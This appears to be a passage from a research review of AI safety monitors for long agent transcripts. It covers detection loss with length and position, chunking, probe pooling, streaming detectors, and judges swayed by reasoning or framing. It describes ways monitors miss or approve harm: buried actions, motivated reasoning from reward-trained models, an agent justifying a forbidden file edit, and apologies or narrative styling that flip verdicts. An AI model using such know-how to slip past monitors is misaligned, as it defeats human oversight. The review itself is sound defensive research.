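Transcripts of AI agents writing software often exceed 500,000 tokens, far longer than the texts in most of these tests. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) measured how well three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged transcripts of this size. Each model had to say whether a transcript contained harmful actions, using instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact.

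They ran two tests. In the harder one, they took transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous and added harmless coding sessions before them or on both sides. In the easier one, they inserted an obviously harmful command into a harmless session. The filler was real work by a coding agent, which makes these tests more realistic than ones that use encyclopaedia text as filler.

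In the harder test, the judges missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity (about 600,000 words) than in the original transcripts. A high ratio can mean that a judge was very good on short transcripts. For example, a miss rate that rises from 1% to 30% has increased 30-fold, while one that rises from 40% to 80% has only doubled, even though the second judge now misses far more.

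Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each judge model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the false positive rate precisely. Comparing the same judge across transcript lengths is therefore more reliable than comparing different judges. We can't tell how much of the loss comes from a judge overlooking an action and how much from it applying a higher threshold for flagging anything in a long transcript.

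Judges did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it, a judge without extended reasoning caught 5% of the subtle actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less. Obvious commands were also hardest to find in the middle, and no judge caught all of them at the greatest length.

The study also tried several ways to improve the judges:

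- **More reasoning** usually raised recall, but not always. Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger reasoning allowance it was given, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from one when the filler came before the subtle actions.
- **Reminders** after every tool call, telling the judge to look for harmful actions, helped it find obvious commands. They didn't help with subtle actions that had 300,000 tokens of filler on each side.
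- **Judging the transcript at several points as it grows** also helped, because an action is then near the end of the text at one of the checks. The judge still reads everything up to that point, so this differs from chunking, and it costs more.
- **Fine-tuning** gave narrow gains. Training GPT-4.1 on transcripts with inserted one-line commands greatly improved its score on the very similar easier test, but made no statistically significant difference on the harder one. Training it to check made-up company records against a policy helped slightly on the easier test and made it worse on the harder one.

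The limited success of reminders suggests that forgetting the task is only part of the problem. A reminder can prompt a judge to check for a command that is plainly out of place, but recognising a subtle action may require connecting it with other parts of the transcript. The fine-tuned model may also have learned only to detect commands that look out of place, without getting better at judging long transcripts overall.

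Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, and these may do considerably better. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* found mixed improvement between generations, which is a reason to measure this instead of assuming it. All the dangerous actions were also confined to a short stretch of the transcript, so the results don't cover harm that builds up over many steps.

Long transcripts can also cause the opposite error. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard judges gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than harmful ones.

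### Why the studies disagree about position

The table lists the positions in order, from easiest to hardest, for each type of task.

| Task | Length of text | Easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from one of several passages | 10 to 30 passages | Start or end, then middle |
| Retrieving a fact (*HELMET*) | Up to 128,000 tokens | End, then middle, often with the start last |
| Solving a problem among similar problems | Up to 64,000 tokens | End, then middle (start not tested) |
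| Labelling a prompt in filler (*LongGuard*) | Up to 32,768 words | Start or end, then middle |
| Labelling a response in filler (*LongGuard*) | Up to 32,768 words | Start, then everywhere else |
| Listing harmful sentences | 1,500 tokens | Start, then middle, then end |
| Judging a coding transcript | Hundreds of thousands of tokens | Start or end, then middle |

In most of the studies, passages in the middle were harder to detect than those at one or both ends. The clearest exception is Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study, which used very short lists and found the end hardest. In *LongGuard*, the middle was only slightly harder in short texts, and the gap grew with length. At 1,500 tokens, the gap may be too small to outweigh other effects, such as a model stopping its list too early.

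The tasks also differ in how much a model has to find. A model answering a question needs to find one passage, and a judge can return "harmful" after finding one clear violation. A model listing harmful sentences has to keep looking until the end of the transcript. Missing the last few lowers its recall, while a judge that had already found an earlier violation would still give the right verdict.

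Chen and colleagues think guards check both ends of a user's message for instructions but rely mainly on the start of a reply. If so, the same passage could be easier or harder to detect depending on whether the developer gives the reasoning trace to the guard as a prompt or as a response.

Technical limits can also make harmful passages at the end of a text look harder to detect than they are. When Chen and colleagues put unsafe prompts at the very end of the text, recall fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768. Some guards can't process a text that long, and if the software cuts off the excess, a passage at the end may never reach them.

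Filler that resembles the target can create a large position effect even where neutral filler creates almost none. A harmful command in a coding transcript is surrounded by hundreds of ordinary commands that look much like it, which may be one reason the middle was so difficult for Martin and Roger's judges. In *LongGuard*, filler that shared only a subject with the target slightly helped the guards, but filler of the same form gives a model more candidates to confuse with the target.

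None of these studies varied the position of a harmful passage within a reasoning trace, so we don't know which position is hardest there. Anyone testing a detector on traces would need to try several positions at realistic lengths and report each score separately, because an average can hide large differences. MiMo-v2-Flash, for example, scored 96% at the end and 8% in the middle, which average to 52%.

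## Splitting the transcript and combining the scores

A 40-word harmful passage makes up about 0.1% of a 32,768-word transcript, but nearly a third of a 128-word piece. Splitting the transcript into short pieces and judging each one, called chunking, therefore removes most of the dilution without changing the guard. But it also gives the guard many more chances to raise a false alarm, and it can separate a passage from the context that explains it. A related problem arises with probes, which score every token and need a rule, called pooling, to combine thousands of scores into one verdict.

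### Chunking in *LongGuard*

The simplest version of chunking cuts the text into consecutive pieces, has the guard judge each one separately, and flags the text if the guard flags any piece. Chen and colleagues tried pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. As with their sharpening method, they used chunking only when the guard had read the whole text and not flagged it, and they chose the settings by the text's length and type.

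The table shows F1 for the six guards, first on passages in filler and then on ReasoningShield's traces lengthened with Wikipedia text.

| Guard | Passages, whole (%) | Passages, chunked (%) | Traces, whole (%) | Traces, chunked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 50.0 | 77.4 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 48.4 | 79.6 | 19.6 | 69.5 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 53.8 | 82.8 | 11.6 | 76.4 |
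| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Mean | 64.9 | 82.0 | 53.6 | 76.0 |

On the lengthened traces, the whole gain came from the first three guards, all built on the same Llama model. The other three already scored 78% or more, and their scores stayed the same or fell slightly with chunking. Some of the gain may have little to do with dilution, because 36% of NemotronGuardV3's responses at 32,768 words contained no readable verdict, and shorter inputs probably fixed many of those.

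Chunking removed most of the effect of length. As texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the guards' mean F1 fell from 83% to 40% without chunking, but only from 85% to 79% with it. Chunk size made little difference. On the longest texts, mean F1 ranged from 76% with 64-word chunks to 78% with 256-word chunks. Chunking also helped with other kinds of filler, by 12 points for computer code and 24 points for chatbot conversations.

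### The price in false alarms

Suppose a guard wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and its errors on different chunks are independent. It correctly passes one chunk with probability 1 − f, and all n chunks of a harmless transcript with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The false positive rate for the whole transcript is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 100 chunks, an f of 0.1% gives a false positive rate of 9.5% for the whole transcript, and an f of 1% gives 63%. To keep the whole-transcript rate at 1%, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 10,000. At a rate of 9.5%, if one transcript in a hundred is harmful and the guard catches 90% of those, only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

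Errors on chunks of the same transcript are usually correlated, because the chunks share a subject and a style. This correlation lowers the share of transcripts that are flagged, but concentrates the errors on certain users. Suppose f still averages 1%, but all the errors fall in the one transcript in ten that is about chemistry, where the guard flags 10% of the chunks. With 100 chunks per transcript, the guard flags 10% of transcripts overall instead of 63%, but it flags a chemist nearly every time. Whatever the correlation, the overall rate can't be lower than f or higher than nf.

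*LongGuard* shows both the growth in false alarms and the effect of correlation. With 64-word chunks, the six guards' mean false positive rate rose as follows:

| Chunks in the text | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 22 |
| 16 | 31 |
| 64 | 44 |
| 256 | 64 |
| 512 | 75 |

The increase between 4 and 16 chunks corresponds to an f of about 1%. The rate at 512 chunks was 75%, but it would have been over 99% if every later chunk had added the same independent risk. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain texts or guards. Larger chunks lowered the rate because there were fewer of them. With 512-word chunks, the rate on the longest texts was 35%.

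Choosing the chunk size by length reduced this problem, but the mean false positive rate on passages in filler still rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The rate also rose on the Qwen Team's lengthened outputs, from 26.3% to 31.5%. It fell slightly on ReasoningShield's traces, from 24.9% to 23.7%, presumably because chunking replaced some unreadable verdicts with correct ones.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary transcripts because they are biased in two opposite directions. The safe passages came from safety benchmarks and often dealt with risky subjects, so the guards flagged 14% of the texts even when there was only one chunk. But the team had removed any filler that a guard flagged, so the filler caused fewer false alarms than ordinary text would. This second bias grows with length, since nearly all the chunks in a long text are filler.

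### Harm that doesn't fit in one chunk

Splitting a transcript into fixed-length chunks will sometimes split a harmful passage. If the passage has p words and each chunk has W words, the chance that a boundary falls inside the passage is (p − 1)/W, for p ≤ W. A 40-word passage has about a 30% chance of being split with 128-word chunks and about an 8% chance with 512-word chunks.

If each 128-word chunk repeats the last 40 words of the one before, any harmful passage of up to 40 words will appear whole in at least one chunk. This overlap creates about 45% more chunks to judge. False alarms should increase by less than that, because neighbouring chunks share text and the guard will tend to make the same mistakes on both.

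Overlap doesn't help when the parts of a violation are far apart. Suppose an agent reads an instruction not to change a certain file and edits that file 300 steps later. Neither step is harmful by itself, and no reasonable overlap would put them in the same chunk. Missing context can also cause false alarms, for example when a chunk contains a threat from a novel but not the request to write the novel.

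*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much context matters. It describes Anthropic's classifiers for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system used one classifier for the user's request and another that saw only the model's answer. Its replacement judged the answer together with the conversation so far. Paid testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement, about half the rate. But two failures are very few to base a rate on, and the replacement also used a larger model to judge answers, which may explain part of the improvement.

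Giving the guard the user's request and the task's rules along with every chunk restores some context and takes little extra compute. A developer could also add a running summary of the earlier chunks. In the file example, this would work if the summary mentioned the instruction. But when the summary is written, it isn't yet clear which details will matter 300 steps later. A summary could also repeat the model's justification for a harmful step and make the step look acceptable.

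Chen and colleagues did not test overlap or summaries. Their test would be a poor way to measure the benefit of summaries, because each harmful passage was a complete item from a safety dataset and a guard rarely needed distant text to recognise it. Their results show that chunking works well for self-contained passages, but not how much worse it does on violations that build up over a transcript.

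### Rules for combining scores

Flagging a text if any chunk is flagged is the strictest way to combine verdicts. Probes allow subtler rules, because they give every token a numerical score. Call the scores z₁ to zₙ, where a positive score means that harm is more likely than not. The common pooling rules are:

- Mean pooling averages all the scores: (1/n) Σ zⱼ.
- Maximum pooling takes the highest score: max zⱼ.
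- Attention-weighted pooling takes a weighted average, Σ e^(aⱼ) zⱼ / Σ e^(aⱼ), where aⱼ is a second learned score for how relevant token j is.
- The maximum of rolling means averages every run of w consecutive tokens and takes the highest average: maxₜ (1/w)(zₜ₋w₊₁ + … + zₜ).
- The maximum of a moving average updates a running value at each token, mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁, and takes the highest value it reaches. A smaller α gives more smoothing.

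An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A 10,000-token text contains a harmful passage of 20 consecutive tokens that each score 4, and the other 9,980 tokens each score −2. The mean is

(20 × 4 − 9,980 × 2) / 10,000 = −1.99

so mean pooling calls the text harmless. Now take a harmless text of the same length in which one stray token scores 5 and the rest score −2. The table gives the result of each rule for both texts, using rolling windows of 10 tokens, an α of 0.5, and each token's own score as its relevance.

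| Pooling rule | Text with harmful passage | Text with stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.0 | −1.3 |
| Maximum of moving average | 4.0 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean misses the passage, and the maximum flags both texts. Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the stray token scores higher than the real passage. The moving average also flags both texts, but a threshold of 2 would separate them.

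Attention weighting classifies both texts correctly, but narrowly. If the first text were ten times as long, with the same 20 harmful tokens, its score would fall from 0.7 to −1.6. The same dilution affects the guards' attention. The maximum of rolling means would still be 4.0, but this method can miss very short passages. With a window of 10, three tokens scoring 4 each would average −0.2 with their neighbours and go unflagged, though four such tokens would be flagged.

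### Probes on very long prompts

Google DeepMind ran into these problems while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts lengthened with public code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last code repository.

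| Detector | Pooling | Harmful prompts missed (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | Attention-weighted | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe | Maximum of moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| MultiMax probe | Sum of several maxima | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Rolling attention probe | Maximum of rolling weighted means | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | Attention-weighted | 1.3 | 1.2 |
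| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | – | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The results closely match the invented example. Averaging over the whole prompt missed nearly all the harmful requests, while rules based on a maximum found them but raised many more false alarms. The MultiMax probe learns several scores for each token, takes the maximum of each score across tokens and adds up the maximums. A version with 20 scores per token flagged 82% of the harmless prompts, probably because each additional maximum is another chance for a stray token to raise the total.

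The team selected the rolling attention probe for further work. It takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. It was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at finding harmful requests in long prompts, but had a slightly higher false alarm rate. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, so attention weighting can work on long prompts if the training data includes them. However, this training took 22 times as much compute.

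The selected probe performed much worse when harm emerged gradually. It missed 26% of synthetic conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns, and flagged 11% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. A 10-token window suits a request stated in one place. The activations in that window contain some earlier context, but evidently not enough to classify many of these conversations correctly.

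Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, and gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses. Different weights would have changed both columns of the table. They also tested the probes only on user messages, and a complete request surrounded by unrelated code probably stands out more than a harmful step in a reasoning trace.

### Training a probe to ignore stray tokens

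Smoothing can be part of a probe's training as well as its final classification. Cunningham and colleagues averaged a probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one token with an unusually high score couldn't make a whole conversation count as harmful. When running the trained probe, they instead used a moving average, which is simpler because it requires storing only one number.

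They also changed how the probe learns from its mistakes. Their training labels said whether a whole conversation was harmful, but not where. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so it would settle on a probability of about 50%. The team instead gave the error at each position t a weight of

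wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on high scores. Suppose a harmful conversation has 100 positions scoring −4 and one scoring 4. With τ = 1, the 100 low-scoring positions together get about 3% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless conversation, a confident mistake gets most of the weight, so the probe learns to avoid it.

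Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. The team tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get dangerous weapons information from a model. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, the probe missed a harmful answer in about 1.4% of the test conversations. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the conversations had at most 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work on the very long inputs in the Gemini tests.

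Anthropic later tested a full system in which a second classifier checks what the probe marks as suspicious. It ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic without acting on the results. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.05%.

Probes trained this way still raise false alarms on specialist vocabulary. According to He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, the weighting lets a few high-scoring tokens dominate, and harmless conversations between biologists contain plenty of those. They changed the training in two ways. The first was to score a conversation by the average of its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens:

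z = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest windows, with K = 8

The second was a penalty for uneven scores among the most suspicious-looking windows. They applied it only to harmless conversations, because a harmful one may have real evidence in several places.

The table compares the methods on conversations about chemical weapons and ordinary chemistry. It reports log-space AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks harmful conversations above harmless ones, with extra weight on low false positive rates.

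| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, as in the Gemini probes | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Smoothing and weighting, as in Constitutional Classifiers++ | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Eight highest windows with penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

The order is the same for all three models, but the gains over smoothing and weighting are modest. For Llama, the 2.8-point gain is about the size of the variation between training runs. In the headline result, which looks larger, the new method raised recall on biology conversations at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong baselines. If that is a proportional increase, a recall of 50% would become 68%.

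Averaging the top eight windows may do little to reduce the effect of isolated spikes. The windows overlap, so a single very high token raises all 16 windows that contain it, enough to fill the top eight. The rule does favour passages longer than one window, but most of the protection against a lone high token comes from averaging within each window.

The Gemini method's low score here is consistent with its success on long prompts, because its rule was designed for 900,000 tokens and these conversations averaged about 3,000. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe still does poorly on long harmless conversations full of technical terms. This is a serious limitation for checking reasoning traces, since a model working on a chemistry problem may use such terms for thousands of words.

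### Scoring text as the model writes it

A streaming detector scores text while the model is still writing, so a provider can stop an answer before the user sees all of it, or stop an agent before it acts. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the basic procedure. At each new token, the detector uses only the request and the text so far to decide between "safe" and "unsafe", and the first "unsafe" verdict stops the model.

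Most streaming detectors are probes or guards that return a score directly. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that a guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict is too slow for streaming, because it would need to reason again at every check.

Researchers scoring streaming detectors usually count a response as flagged if the detector triggers at any point, as in *NExT-Guard* (2026). This is maximum pooling over time, so longer texts produce more false alarms, just as splitting a text into more chunks does. Developers limit these false alarms by requiring more than one unsafe token. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, triggers after two in a row.

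*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Streaming Content Monitor, which triggers once it has marked k tokens as unsafe anywhere in the response. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. That is a good trade-off for ordinary answers, but a fixed total works badly on long traces. If a detector wrongly marks one token in 1,000, a harmless 20,000-token trace will contain about 20 marked tokens, and a limit of 10 will almost always stop it. Requiring two marked tokens in a row would stop only about 2% of such traces if the errors were independent. The real figure would be higher, because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together.

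### How quickly streaming detectors react

Streaming detectors can react within a few words, but their speed depends on how many false alarms a provider will accept. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, compared three detectors on 813 unsafe responses with the first unsafe sentence marked. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of a separate set of safe responses. Delay is the median number of tokens from the start of the unsafe text to the first flag.

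| Detector | Recall at 5% (%) | Delay at 5% (tokens) | Recall at 1% (%) | Delay at 1% (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 84.7 | 7 | 61.0 | 17 |
| ToRA | 83.6 | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
| SingProbe | 71.8 | 7 | 48.5 | 12 |

SingProbe is a probe on the model that writes the response. ToRA, the team's own method, adds a small trained component to that model and does nearly as well as the separate guard. ToRA learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels, which may partly explain why the two have similar recall.

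Even a delay of 17 tokens is only about 13 words. The drop in recall matters more, because at the 1% limit the best detector misses 39% of the unsafe responses. A detector set to the 1% limit on ordinary responses also wouldn't stay at 1% on reasoning traces many times as long.

A detector can also try to predict harm before it appears. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be. For each training target, they had four language models each write four continuations of an unfinished response, scored all 16 with an existing guard and averaged the scores.

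On the same 813 responses, StreamGuard's eight-billion-parameter version triggered by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, triggered later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. The figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. Both guards had a false positive rate of about 4.5% on safe responses that look harmful, so StreamGuard's advantage is probably real, though small. Prediction may work less well on reasoning traces, because models often start towards a harmful answer and then change course. Even a guard that correctly estimates that harm is likely would stop some traces that were about to become safe.

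The bigger problem with the test is that the unsafe sentence comes first in 91% of the 813 responses, as Kavumba and colleagues note. A detector can do well by reacting to the request and the opening words, so these results provide very little evidence about whether it can find a harmful sentence deep in a long text.

Other streaming tests have similar limits. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks text one sentence at a time, reports detecting 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.4%. The Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. But in its dataset, 46% of the sentences in harmful responses were harmful, so the monitor rarely had to process much text before reaching one.

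In Chen and colleagues' tests with harmless filler, the recall of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream fell from 85% at 256 words to 69% at 4,096 and 18% at 32,768. At 32,768 words, it did worse than the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard, which caught 33%. Scoring each token as it arrives doesn't prevent dilution, because the guard still spreads its attention over everything that came before. A developer could restart the guard every few hundred words, but that would be another form of chunking, with the same false alarms and loss of context.

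## When the judge accepts the reasoning it is judging

A judge can find the harmful step in a trace and still approve the step, because the trace often includes an argument that it is acceptable. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to edit a certain file. The agent later reasons that the rule must exist to protect the live system, that this copy is only for testing, and that editing it would respect what the user really wanted. It then edits the file. The judge reads the violation and the argument together and has to decide whether the argument is valid, as it sometimes is.

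In most of the harmful traces in *HarmThoughts*, the model gave no excuse just before it started on the harmful task. But some kinds of training make models more likely to argue for what they are about to do, and those arguments can persuade a judge, as they can people.

### Training that produces excuses

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to behave in one way, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. They trained it separately in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. In the other four, which involved everyday choices, they rewarded it for recommending either the safe option, the risky option, an immediate payoff or a larger payoff later. Each setting had about 230 training prompts and 60 test prompts.

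Training ran for ten rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, each with a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. A scoring rule rated the responses. For harmful requests, a second copy of Llama 3 rated compliance from 1 to 10, and the score was s = Σ i·pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the copy gave to rating i. For choices, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise.
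3. The model trained on the best and worst response to each prompt, which made responses like the best one more likely and responses like the worst one less likely.

The scoring penalised responses that didn't separate the reasoning from the answer, but it didn't target what the reasoning said.

The principles appeared only at test time. For harmful requests, for example, the principles were to consider the user's intent and the possible risks. The longer a model had trained, the more often it broke the principles and the more it distorted them in its reasoning to justify its response. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. In one trace, the model decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society, because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

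Part of this may come from the prompt, which in the four choice settings had the model give its preferred answer before going through the principles. That order invites excuses. When the model was simply told to follow the principles, it obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training.

Motivated reasoning can mislead a judge even when the model doesn't hide its reasons. The trace can accurately record how the model reached its answer, but the reasoning itself is slanted. Making traces more accurate therefore wouldn't solve this problem.

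### The same judge with and without the trace

To see whether these traces mislead a judge, Howe and Carroll used Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the extra training, as the judge. They chose a small model because companies often monitor their models with smaller, cheaper ones. The judge evaluated each response twice, once with the principles, the trace and the answer, and once with the trace removed. They counted the violations that the judge caught without the trace but approved after reading it.

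This number rose over training in all five settings, but it is a count rather than a share of violations, and the number of violations was rising too. A model that breaks its principles more often gives the judge more chances to be wrong, even if each trace is no more persuasive than before. The count also leaves out violations that the judge caught only because it could read the trace. So the experiment shows that reading a trace can make a small judge abandon a correct verdict, but not how often this happens per violation, or whether the judge would do better overall without traces. Each experiment was also run only once, on about 60 test prompts per setting.

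A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did much better, and the trace misled it in at most two of about 60 cases, no matter how long the model had trained. In one case that fooled it, the principles called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, partly because "I may not even need it in a year". Gemini reasoned through the case and accepted this.

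This is encouraging, but the judge was probably much more capable than the model it was judging. A company that monitors its own best model may have no stronger judge to use. Two capable models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also refused to rate the reasoning in most of the responses to harmful requests.

### Why the case goes no further

One way to save money is to have a cheap judge read every trace and send only the suspicious ones to a stronger judge. Howe and Carroll point out that this fails when the cheap judge accepts a trace's reasoning, because it then labels the trace "safe" and the stronger judge never reads it.

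If the first judge forwards a share r₁ of harmful traces to the second, and the second catches a share r₂ of those, the system catches a share r₁r₂ of all harmful traces. With r₁ at 70%, total recall can't exceed 70%, even if the second judge is perfect. Forwarding uncertain cases as well would help only if persuasive traces left the first judge unsure.

### Apologies, sources and storytelling

Judges can also change their verdicts because of framing, which is wording that presents content as acceptable without changing the content or giving a real argument for it. Most experiments on framing use final replies instead of traces, which makes it easier to hold the content fixed.

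Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on replies to 576 safety-related prompts. In one test, each judge compared a reply with a copy of that reply that had a short addition, and had to say which was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. When the addition was an apology, nine judges preferred the copy, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One judge was almost unaffected, and one preferred the original by 49 points.

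These margins exaggerate the practical effect, because the two texts differed only in the addition. In a more realistic test, the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's replies changed that model's share of wins by at most 15 points.

The team tested whether citing an invented source would make judges favour a reply. No judge clearly favoured these replies, and several marked them down, in one case by 48 points. The team did not settle on a reason. A source may look out of place next to harmful text, or the judges may have recognised it as fake.

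In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of the whole reply instead of adding to it. They had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in three styles: a bulleted list, a news report and a narrative. A person who could not see the original labels then labelled the rewritten replies, and the two sets of labels matched 99% to 100% of the time. The narrative style had the largest effect on the four judges, all trained safety classifiers.

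| Judge | Miss rate, original (%) | Miss rate, narrative (%) | False positive rate, original (%) | False positive rate, narrative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 24 points, meaning it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful replies. For the first three judges, false alarms fell as misses rose, so the narrative style made them more lenient about both harmful and harmless replies. But misses rose by more than false alarms fell, so these judges also got worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, and their accuracy dropped by 2 to 8 points. Llama Guard became slightly stricter. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate.

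### Verdicts that flip

The most careful measurements come from Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*. They added a short fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, without changing the replies themselves. Six of the texts made harmful replies sound more acceptable, and three made refusals sound more dangerous. For each judge, they measured the flip rate, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after they added the text. They also ran most judges three times on the unmodified replies to see how often verdicts changed by chance.

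The table gives each judge's highest flip rate across the six texts used on harmful replies.

| Judge | Highest flip rate (%) | Disagreement with itself on repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
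| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Of these judges, only Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4o-mini had a serious problem, and their weaknesses differed. One text flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's, while another flipped 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's and 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's. Some texts backfired. One that imitated a short passage of safety reasoning, perhaps the closest of the nine to a real trace, flipped 2.4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but led Claude to catch ten harmful replies it had previously missed.

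The largest effects came from texts that contained a claim as well as a change in tone. Texts that only changed the tone flipped about 2% of verdicts on the two weaker judges. The texts with claims are probably more representative of reasoning traces, which can contain many claims about the user, the task and the purpose of a rule.

The wrong verdicts were also stable. Of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, 12.3% flipped on a single run and 11.9% flipped on all three repeats. A system that abstained whenever repeated verdicts disagreed would have abstained on almost none of these cases. GPT-4o-mini was less consistent, giving conflicting verdicts on 10% of replies with the text that most damaged its verdicts.

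Two people checked a sample of 100 flips, with one of the researchers doing most of the checking. They confirmed 90 as errors by the judge, and the other ten came from mistakes in the dataset's labels. The general-purpose judges were all small or mid-sized models, so these rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current judges would perform.

### Judges that know what depends on the verdict

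Framing can also come from the judge's instructions. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three judges the consequences of their scores. Depending on the condition, low-scoring models would face retraining or permanent shutdown, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The judges labelled the same 1,520 replies under each condition and under neutral instructions.

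The largest change was in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model judging subtly harmful replies to HarmBench prompts. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. This is odd, because the risk of releasing an unsafe model to millions of people should make a judge stricter.

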